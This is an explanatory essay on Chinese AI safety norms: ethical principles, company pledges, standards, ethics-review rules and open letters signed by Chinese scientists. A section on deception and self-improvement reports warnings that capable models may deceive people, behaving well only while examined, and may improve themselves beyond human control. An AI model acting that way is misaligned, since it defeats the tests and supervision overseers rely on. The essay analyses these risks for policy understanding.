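# Safety norms and statements of the Chinese AI research community

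## Who speaks for Chinese AI research and in what kinds of document

Since 2019, Chinese AI scientists, research institutes and companies have published norms for what AI developers should do and should never do. The earliest were lists of ethical principles. Later documents include warnings of human extinction that Chinese professors signed alongside Western colleagues, pledges by companies to test their models, and technical standards that list the dangers a developer has to check for.

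Much of the foreign interest in these texts comes from the question of whether norms held by scientists in rival countries can limit what either country builds. China and the United States compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and each has reason to worry that its own caution will give the other an advantage. In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Sheehan (2024) judged that this pressure would make any binding international agreement "a long shot". In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argued for "AI safety in parallel", which he called modest and pragmatic but vital. If neither government can bind the other, much depends on what researchers and companies in each country already expect of themselves.

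A few terms recur in the texts. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Misuse* means deliberately using AI to cause harm, for instance by mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has distinguished misuse (*lanyong*) from accidents (*wuyong*). According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhang wants law and public opinion to restrain misuse, and rigorous evaluation to prevent accidents. A *red line* is a behaviour or capability that developers should never allow an AI system to have. *Open weights* are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can run or alter the model. Many leading Chinese developers release models this way, and they cannot recall a release if they later discover a danger.

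### The speakers and their ties to the state

University professors are the most prominent voices. Company executives often dominate public argument about AI policy in the United States, but Sheehan observes that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape it. Academics tend to fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, spent thirty years at American universities before moving to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Zhang Ya-Qin, also at Tsinghua, served with Yao as a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned to survey the evidence. Fu Ying, a diplomat and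 former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads a Tsinghua centre on international security.

All of them work in a system that the Communist Party supervises. University presidents are generally party officials, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) note in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, and research priorities follow national objectives. This closeness to the party also gives professors access to political leaders that few of their American colleagues have. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has written Yao a public letter of praise.

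Zeng Yi belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance policy. He also directs an institute that serves as a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In 2023 he signed two foreign warnings, the open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the Statement on AI Risk, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American research institute that campaigns on extinction risk.

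State-backed laboratories both study AI risk and work to advance Chinese AI. The Beijing city government and the science ministry fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and the Shanghai city government funds the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024). BAAI, chaired by Huang Tiejun, develops large models and hosts one of the country's main AI conferences. Zhou Bowen, who spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, directs the Shanghai laboratory. It exists chiefly to support China's AI industry but has become one of the country's most active centres of safety research. Gao Wen, who addressed the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, on AI in 2018, heads a third state-backed institution, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. Its close links to the Chinese military make it an awkward partner for foreigners, regardless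 of Gao's views on risk.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is even closer to government because it is a think tank inside the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It manages the AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), the body behind the companies' pledges, and it tests models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how companies register their models for the tests. Companies have a commercial reason to register, since a good score helps persuade customers.

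Companies depend on the state mainly for permission. They may not offer a generative AI product to the Chinese public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, has reviewed it. The state can also decide who owns a company and who finances it. In April 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, a developer of AI agents, and in May the state semiconductor fund was negotiating to lead a financing round for DeepSeek, as ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports.

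A few groups work outside government, universities and industry. The best known is Concordia AI in Beijing. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, called it an "independent social enterprise" in *Chinese AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its staff take part in national standards committees, advise government bodies and help AI companies write safety frameworks, so even as an independent group it depends on officials and laboratories continuing to invite it. Concordia AI also publishes a large share of the English-language reporting on Chinese AI safety, so foreign readers often learn about the field from one of its participants.

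People in these positions cannot say everything they think, so their public statements are harder to interpret, though not worthless. Logogram points out that prudent experts avoid contradicting party guidelines and that some repeat messages on instruction, but that scientists have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet settled its view. Logogram also doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, because most of those it cites come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences. This is a good argument about the speeches, but a weaker one about the open letters in English, which are the texts best known abroad.

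Some people and institutions also speak in more than one role. Zhou Bowen chairs a new standards group on AI safety, which met in March 2026 and has vice-chairs from CAICT, from a research institute of the police ministry and from two other bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Several of the same institutions belong to CnAISDA, the network that represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. A warning from Zhou may therefore be a scientist's opinion, a laboratory's research programme or an early sign of a national standard, and the kind of document it appears in helps readers tell which.

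### One word for safety and security

One difficulty in reading any of these documents in English is that the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" (freedom from accident) and "security" (protection from enemies, including political ones).

In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's top leaders, used the term in the sense of public safety when it called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. The phrase appears in a passage on disaster prevention, food and drug safety and biological hazards, so Sheehan concludes that the leaders did not have online content in mind. The political sense appears in a standard for generative AI that Chinese regulators released in March 2025, which lists 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that a set of sample test questions for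 the standard treats Taiwan's democratization as a case of "undermining national unity".

The word *anquan* can have several shades of meaning in a single document. The official English version of CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) has "security and safety" teams, "safety and reliability" evaluations and infrastructure "security", and the Chinese text uses *anquan* in all three places. Foreign analysts disagree about what this means for cooperation.

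### Five kinds of document

*Principles* state general aims. BAAI brought together universities and an industry body to write the Beijing AI Principles in 2019. In 2021, Xue Lan's committee at the science ministry issued ethical norms, including a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Developers cannot be punished for breaching either document, and Sheehan classes the 2021 text as soft law.

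*Signed statements* carry the names of individuals. The 2023 Statement on AI Risk, published by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing such a statement puts the signer's reputation at stake but does not bind their university or laboratory.

*Company commitments* are promises by the firms that build the models. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The signatories describe the arrangement as self-regulation under "the oversight of all stakeholders", and the text contains no penalties. The companies still face some pressure to keep their promises, because the industry ministry guides the alliance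 and CAICT announced in July 2025 that it would use disclosure and testing to get the commitments carried out.

*Technical standards* turn aims into procedures. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the first edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered the third edition in September 2026. DataGuidance's *China* explains that the first edition was guidance, not a mandatory law or a national standard. Other standards have force because the CAC checks models against them. The March 2025 standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language a service supports, and to update it at least once a month.

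A more authoritative document can omit warnings made in the guidance it is based on. TC260's technical guidance of February 2024 encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" such as deception and self-improvement by AI systems, but set no tests for them. Elmgren and Guest found that the draft national standard based on this guidance, released three months later, omitted the passage.

*Binding rules* come from the CAC and other agencies, which can keep a product off the market. The CAC has issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. A more recent regulation, on AI companions, took effect in July 2026 and forbids companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members, as Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports. Elmgren and Guest expect that the CAC would make the decision if Chinese authorities ever stopped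 a model because it was dangerous.

### How much a norm demands

Enforcement is only half of what makes a norm effective. The other half is how much it requires of a developer, and here five strengths are worth distinguishing, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. Naming a risk: the authors state that a danger exists.
2. Promising to test for it: developers undertake to look for the danger in their own models.
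3. Setting a threshold: developers fix in advance the test result that counts as too dangerous.
4. Delaying or withholding a release: developers keep a finished model back when it crosses the threshold.
5. Not building a system: developers leave a certain kind of AI unmade.

Restraint here means giving up something a developer could do and a competitor might do instead. Only two acts meet that definition: withholding a release and not building a system.

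The companies' commitments of December 2024 belong at the second strength, a promise to test. The signatories promise to have specialists attack their models in search of flaws (red-teaming) before every release or update. They also promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines". These resemble thresholds, but each company chooses its own, and the text gives no figure or example. No signatory promises to hold back a model that fails. The July 2025 version has the same strength, but it adds misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios" and omits a line about "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

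Stronger norms are not always better enforced. Scientists can call for the strongest norms in a joint statement, but nobody has the power to enforce it. The CAC's pre-launch review does have the force of law, and it reaches the fourth strength because a model that fails cannot legally be sold to the Chinese public. China therefore already has a regulator that can block a release, but its standard lists political content first, and the draft that Elmgren and Guest examined no longer mentioned long-term risks.

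## Responsible development: the principles of 2019 to 2021

When Chinese researchers first set out shared positions on AI in 2019, they were optimistic. They wanted China to develop AI quickly, under ethical principles and for everyone's benefit. The State Council had already combined these aims in its 2017 national AI plan. According to *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021), a study by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, the government wanted the country to have a first set of laws and ethical norms for AI by 2025 and to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Scientists, companies and officials worked out the ethical principles in four texts between May 2019 and September 2021.

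People who held this view did not think ethics would slow AI development. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) quoted Li Renhan of Shanghai University, who helped write the government's version, as saying that AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think" and that supervision should "leave room for exploration and growth". Zeng Yi gave the position a philosophical basis in the slides for a talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, 2020), which traced the idea of harmony between people and AI to Confucian thought. One slide attributed the fear of AI as a competitor or enemy to most Western countries.

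### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng led the drafting of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which BAAI released on 25 May. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed the text the same day. *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, mentions Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as members of that alliance, so these companies seem to have endorsed the principles through it.

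The fifteen principles fall into three groups:

- **Research and development (seven principles).** Developers should do good, serve humanity, take responsibility for consequences, control risks, design systems ethically, include neglected groups, and share platforms openly so that nobody monopolises them.
- **Use (three principles).** Users should know enough to operate a system properly. People whom a system affects should give informed consent and be able to withdraw their data. Education should help everyone adapt.
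- **Governance (five principles).** Governments and institutions should be careful with applications that threaten many jobs, cooperate across borders, adapt rules as the technology changes, write detailed guidelines for particular fields, and plan for the long term.

"Control Risks" comes closest to technical safety. Under it, developers should keep improving "the maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability of AI systems" to protect data, the system itself and its surroundings. The clause treats controllability, like reliability, as a quality that engineers improve over time, and it sets no minimum. A developer can therefore comply by making a system somewhat more controllable, even if they still cannot dependably stop it.

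In "Harmony and Cooperation", the drafters hoped that cooperation across disciplines, organisations and regions would help to "avoid malicious AI race", but they did not explain what makes a race malicious. Read strictly, the phrase does not cover ordinary competition, which suits a country whose government had just announced that it meant to lead the field. The drafters proposed sharing experience of governance and made no commitment to slow down, even on condition that rivals do the same. Still, a state-backed Chinese institute was describing a race as a danger as early as 2019. Zeng told Xinhua that only "coordination on a global scale" could produce AI that benefits both humanity and nature.

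"Long-term Planning" is the most unusual of the fifteen principles. It encourages continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most intellectual tasks, and of superintelligence, which would far surpass them. TechNode, an English-language news site on Chinese technology, thought this gave the text more substance than the principles published a few days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. However, the clause requires little. Research "should be encouraged" and "strategic designs should be considered", but developers don't have to test for any risks.

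The drafters also did not describe what might go wrong, but Zeng's slides from 2020 give some idea of what he had in mind. He quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. He also sketched a future in which humans become more like machines and machines more like humans, until both are superintelligent conscious beings. Zeng evidently thought that people should study the risks of superintelligence but might also grow together with it.

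### The pledge, the Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms

Six days after BAAI's release, the AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline. The alliance's 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to the description published with New America's *Translation* (2019) of the draft. Under Article 5, signatories would ensure that people can supervise an AI system and promptly take it over, to avoid "loss of system control". This is a firmer demand than "Control Risks" because it requires that someone be able to step in.

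The wording suggests the failure of a single system, such as a driverless car that stops responding, more than a general loss of human power over AI. Article 1 is broader and would commit signatories to preventing AI from "weakening and replacing humanity's position". New America could not tell whether all the alliance's members would sign a final version. The alliance's safety commitments of December 2024 do have named signatories.

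Xue Lan's expert committee, which the science ministry had set up earlier that year, issued the government's version on 17 June 2019. New America's *Translation* (2019) of the committee's Governance Principles lists seven members, including Zeng, Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen (then at the online retailer JD.com) and Yin Qi of Megvii, a facial-recognition company. The eight principles cover harmony, fairness, inclusivity, privacy, "secure/safe and controllable" systems, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile governance", which means adjusting the rules as AI develops.

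Zeng helped lead the drafting of this text too, according to *Yi Zeng*, an interview for a Chinese science journal (Jia, 2020). The Beijing text had come out three weeks earlier, but the committee did not keep the two clauses that set it apart. It replaced AGI and superintelligence with "increasingly advanced AI". It also dropped the mention of a malicious race and called instead for international cooperation "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". The committee gave no reason in the text, but it may have needed blander wording to get the document through a ministry.

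In September 2021 the same committee published the Ethical Norms, with six basic requirements and eighteen specific ones. The best-known line says that AI should always be under human control. In CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, this line follows a list of rights to accept or refuse an AI service, to leave it at any time, and to shut a system down at any time. The committee was thinking at least partly of customers and the services they use. The passage does not deal with cases where nobody is technically able to shut a system down, which would make the right to do so of little help. The committee also told readers not to "underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks".

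| Text | Issuer | Does it name loss of control? | Does anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, 25 May 2019 | BAAI, with universities, research institutes and an industry alliance | No, but it asks for better "controllability" | No |
| Joint Pledge (draft), 31 May 2019 | AIIA | Yes, as "loss of system control" | No; the alliance interprets the text, which has no penalties |
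| Governance Principles, 17 June 2019 | Expert committee of the science ministry | No, but systems should be "controllable" | No |
| Ethical Norms, 25 September 2021 | The same committee | Not in those words; AI should always be "under human control" | No; the text has neither penalties nor an enforcement procedure |

The differences in the third column may be smaller than they look. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition of "loss of control" and generally treats it as the opposite of control. On that understanding, asking for controllable systems already includes a warning against losing control of them.

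### Vague wording and mass surveillance

Critics objected that the principles were too vague to guide anyone. TechNode called such texts "fluffy, feel-good utterances we can all agree on" and asked for technical detail on how to build systems that follow the stated values.

The second concerned what China was already doing with AI. TechNode believed that the Beijing drafters had probably written in good faith, but found their principles hard to take seriously given the mass surveillance of ethnic minorities. It pointed to a state-funded paper from August 2018 on models that identify people's ethnicity. It also noted that Alibaba, one of the companies behind the principles, had brought a city-management system with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras to Shanghai in May 2019, the month the principles were released. MIT Technology Review was more hopeful. It acknowledged that the talk of privacy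 and freedom was easy to dismiss as disingenuous, but saw "a surprising willingness" in Chinese policy circles to discuss the subject.

Two years later MERICS made this criticism most fully. It said few companies had turned their principles into procedures. Megvii was one of the exceptions, with an ethics committee meant to advise its board, but a foreign expert the company listed as a member said he had never joined. Companies that made ethical pledges were also supplying the police with facial recognition and tools for analysing ethnic minorities.

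MERICS did not think China's leaders saw a contradiction here. The Communist Party ranks stability above individual privacy and treats Uighurs in Xinjiang as a terrorist threat, so by its own standards it can use AI against them while trying to keep AI from harming the majority. The Governance Principles leave room for this by placing respect for human rights next to "safeguarding societal security", which MERICS takes to mean stability as the party defines it.

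The drafters' answer to the charge of vagueness was that principles come first and rules follow. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a television report for the state broadcaster CGTN, quoted Zeng on the day the Governance Principles appeared. Zeng promised "more concrete ways" of applying them in Beijing and Shanghai, the first two pilot zones for AI development. The report described the principles as "the basis for future legislation".

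Huang Tiejun and two co-authors argued in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) that engineers must translate principles into software specifications and check a system against them at every stage, from collecting data to running the finished product. Engineers would redesign and retrain any model that failed the checks. The three expected companies, industry groups and governments to adopt standards and regulations as the technical tools improved. They acknowledged that this was still far off, since nobody could yet prove mathematically that a large neural network would behave as specified.

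After the principles' first year, Xue Lan said that more AI companies had written internal policies based on them, but that companies still needed to collect less data and protect it better (Dou, 2020, *China’s AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee’s Head Says*).

None of this answered the objection about surveillance. In slides from 2020, Zeng did criticise facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, as well as delivery apps whose algorithms pushed riders to ride dangerously fast. But these were uses by schools and companies, and the critics' objection was about the police. More rules might not help, because the state could exempt itself. MERICS saw this in the new data-protection rules, which restricted companies but left the government almost free to collect what it wanted. On paper, the Ethical Norms of 2021 apply to any institution that uses AI, which would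 include the police, but nobody can enforce them. This weakness would also matter if a government agency built a dangerous system.

### Which clauses became rules

Enough time has passed to check the drafters' claim that rules would follow, and for many of the clauses they were right.

In January 2021 the standards committee TC260 published a guideline on preventing ethical security risks in AI, according to SESEC (2021), a European project that follows Chinese standards. That July, the science ministry's draft *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (translated by CSET, 2021) called for ethics reviews of research that could endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment. General rules for ethics reviews in science followed in 2023, and on 3 April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued trial measures specifically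 for AI.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) translates these measures in full. Reviewers must consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. All but transparency correspond to basic requirements in the Ethical Norms of 2021, so the compulsory review now covers requirements that nobody could enforce under those norms.

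Universities, research institutes and companies must set up ethics committees. Before a project starts, its leader submits a plan, an account of the data and algorithms, a risk assessment and an emergency plan. Under the standard procedure, at least five committee members meet, and the committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or refuse it. It reviews approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them. To assess controllability, it checks whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. This is close to the human takeover provision in the AIIA's 2019 draft pledge, except that violators now face penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and scientific research.

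A committee can refuse a project before work begins, so the measures could in principle stop someone from building a system, but the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to build it. A second review by outside experts is compulsory for only three kinds of project: systems that merge humans and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health; systems that can sway public opinion or mobilise society; and highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health is at risk. Even these projects may skip the second review if another regulator already checks their ethics as a condition of registration or approval. A chatbot that has to pass the internet regulator's review might therefore be exempt.

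China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026) reports that the government is trying out the system in regions with national pilot zones. Zeng had pointed to those zones seven years earlier.

Other clauses now appear in documents with less legal force. In May 2026 TC260 published guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications, which SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) describes as a "principle-based reference" for companies and regulators. They call for human "judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" at key stages, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). The 2025 edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework added a principle on preventing loss of control, which a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory called a "major leap", according to China Daily.

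National law has changed least. The Cybersecurity Law has contained an article on AI since 1 January 2026. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* quotes the article's instruction to "improve ethical norms for artificial intelligence", which leaves the content of those norms open. China still had no unified AI law when legislators passed the amendment, according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025).

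Privacy protection advanced fastest. MERICS gives much of the credit to angry consumers, so the principles were probably not the main reason. In a 2019 survey, over 70 per cent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. A visitor sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over its face scanners and won. Lawmakers and regulators then tightened the rules on companies' use of personal and biometric data. Concern about work has also had some effect. Geopolitechs reports that ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms must now build human override functions into their algorithms, which addresses the problem Zeng had raised about delivery riders.

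The clauses on the malicious race and on superintelligence have not become rules of this kind. The review measures of 2026 mention neither, and their list of projects for outside review does not include AGI or self-improving systems. Political caution may be part of the reason, but the clauses are also hard to apply in project reviews. A committee that examines a single project can check for biased data, missing logs or the lack of an off switch, but it cannot end a race that depends on what other developers and countries do. On superintelligence, the drafters of 2019 asked only for research, which left regulators no test to apply.

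Xue Lan has since become much more worried about loss of control. In a July 2026 interview with the party newspaper People's Daily, which Pekingnology (2026) translated, he called it the "most concerning" kind of AI risk. He feared that AI could begin to improve itself continuously without human engineers, and said this was "a stage that must be avoided".

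## Chinese scientists who warn of extinction and loss of control

Several prominent Chinese scientists voiced fears like Xue Lan's before he did. They think advanced AI could escape human control, and some think it could end humanity. Foreign readers know them mainly from four open letters, all written by organisations outside China. The letters therefore show what the Chinese signatories were willing to endorse, but their reasons can only be found in their own speeches and interviews.

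### The four letters

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Not building a system is the strongest kind of norm, though the institute proposed it only for a limited time.

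More than 31,000 people signed, including Zeng Yi and, according to Logogram, Huang Tiejun. BAAI builds large models, so Huang was supporting a limit that could one day apply to his own staff.

Other signatories had more ordinary concerns. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* quoted one who did not agree with everything in the letter but worried about job losses and wanted big companies to coordinate their work. Alfonso Ngan, an associate dean at the University of Hong Kong, wanted universities to have time to rethink assessment. A signature on this letter is therefore weak evidence that someone feared extinction. Chinese opinion on the pause was also divided. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, reported that about a third of 566 respondents to an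 online survey supported a pause.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning of extinction. TechNode reported three Chinese experts among more than 370 signatories: Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan, an assistant professor at Tsinghua. The list also includes Zhang Jianyi, a professor at the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Anyone who signed the statement accepted that extinction is a serious possibility. However, it only names a risk, which is the weakest kind of norm, so the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could sign it and continue training larger models.

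The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Niki Iliadis, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international red lines, with strong means of enforcement. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng and Xue Lan signed as individuals. Four Chinese organisations also signed: BAAI, Zeng's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and Z.ai, which develops large models.

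Such an agreement could reach the fifth strength. But the campaign did not ask anyone to endorse a particular red line, and left the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on using it for mass surveillance. The surveillance ban would be awkward for state-funded Chinese institutes, given how the police in China use facial recognition. The organisers say that their explanations may not reflect every signatory's views, so BAAI could support the idea of red lines without accepting the ban on mass surveillance.

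The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* lists Yao and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, among the signatories. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also lists Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

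This norm is also of the fifth strength, and it has no end date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who signed it, described it more mildly. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice the difference may be small, because a requirement to show that superintelligence is safe works as a ban if nobody can meet it.

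Zhang Peng's signature is the most surprising, because a prohibition would limit his own business. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) compared eight leading developers and found that Z.ai was the only one whose leadership had signed. Only staff had signed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nobody had at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. However, Zhang did not promise to stop any work at Z.ai, and the general prohibition the statement calls for would also hold back his competitors.

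### Deception, self-improvement and weak control

MIRI reports that in June 2025 Yao warned that large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that a month later Yao, a theoretical computer scientist, said that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms and that AGI is arriving faster than expected.

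A theorist can prove that a sorting algorithm will put any list in order. No such proof exists for large neural networks, as Huang and his co-authors conceded in 2020, so developers have to rely on tests. If Yao is right about deception, those tests are unreliable, because a capable model could behave well only while people are examining it.

Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned about self-improving AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference, he argued that AI already shows some capacity to improve itself, and that once it runs its own training, it will develop faster and could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement, because each system helps to build a better successor.

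People could keep control of a rapidly improving system if their methods of supervision improved just as fast. But Zheng said that companies and countries gain a temporary strategic advantage by deploying AI quickly, and are then likely to understand and supervise it less well. He devoted only one slide of his speech to safety, and Concordia AI notes that he had not previously spoken in public about the dangers of frontier AI. His remarks are a sign of concern from a well-connected scientist, but not yet a developed theory.

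In 2022 Zhang Bo told an internet conference in Wuzhen that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He meant that neural networks are hard to control and behave unreliably, which is a much looser sense of "lost control" than Zheng's. At the time he considered deepfake fraud a present danger and dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons.

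Zhang Bo also sees a conflict between making machines intelligent and keeping control of them. He has argued that machines cannot become intelligent unless people give them "a certain degree of freedom and initiative". He expects people to lose control of machines that surpass them and wants such machines "restricted and regulated". Logogram points out that Zhang has some incentive to stress the danger because he is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells safeguards for AI systems. But he was making similar criticisms of neural networks before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

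Zeng believes that even unintelligent AI could contribute to extinction. He briefed the United Nations Security Council in July 2023, and the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023) gives the full text. He said that today's systems process information without understanding it and have no grasp of life or death, but that they can exploit human weaknesses and people have found no way to protect themselves against this. He asked that humans always make the final decision on nuclear weapons, and that supervisors of AI-enabled weapons not have more information than they can handle.

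These scientists fear different dangers. In the near term, Zeng worries about people trusting AI too much, a danger that better rules for its use could reduce. Such rules would do little against the systems that worry Yao and Zheng, which could mislead the people supervising them or develop too fast for those people to keep up.

### Stronger shields or a halt

Huang has supported both a halt and a purely technical remedy. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a machine "superbrain" that would be less narrow-minded than people and help humanity overcome its physical limits, though he admitted it might turn out to be a devil instead of an angel. In 2023 he signed the pause letter. In a 2025 interview he said that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields. He did not withdraw his support for the pause, and he claimed that the letter had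 delayed GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime.

The safeguards Huang wants hardly exist. In a 2021 paper on the dangers of AGI, he and six co-authors suggested teaching it human values with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants of a program and keep the most successful. They conceded that this would be extremely difficult and that the only way might be to copy the human brain. Huang has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but he doubts this will happen. According to Logogram, his own academy has not produced much safety research.

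Zhou Bowen has a more definite programme. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a line plotting one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He and his colleagues sort the technical work into three layers:

- **Approximate alignment.** Developers train a model to behave roughly as they want, for example by fine-tuning it on good answers.
- **Intervention.** They add ways to inspect and correct the system more precisely.
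- **Reflection.** The system examines its own actions and improves its understanding of human values.

The third layer becomes more important as systems grow more capable. At the 2025 conference Zhou presented a five-level scale for AGI and argued that systems at the fourth level, which outperform 99 per cent of human experts in many fields, would need this capacity to reflect. Logogram objects that several of the listed techniques are still research goals. If Yao is right about deception, a model's reflections on its own conduct may also be no more trustworthy than its other output.

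Zhou's law also leaves open the most important question, which is whether developers should speed up safety research or slow down other work when safety falls behind. Zhou complains that far too little work goes into safety, and he stresses speeding it up. Read literally, though, the law would require developers to hold back a more capable system until safety had caught up. They would also need a common measure of safety and capability to know whether the two were keeping pace, and nobody has one.

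Zhang Bo hopes for a "third generation" of AI that combines the explicit knowledge of early expert systems with today's learning from data, and that would be more reliable and easier to explain and control. But if intelligence and control conflict, better engineering could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. That may be why he also wants restrictions on machines more intelligent than people.

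Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin went further when they signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Both also helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Even the prohibition they endorsed in the statement would end if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be safe, so its supporters need technical progress as much as Zhou does. The disagreement is about what developers should do until then. Continued development is acceptable to someone who expects safety research to catch up in time or thinks people could recover from a failure, but not to someone who thinks the first serious failure could be the last.

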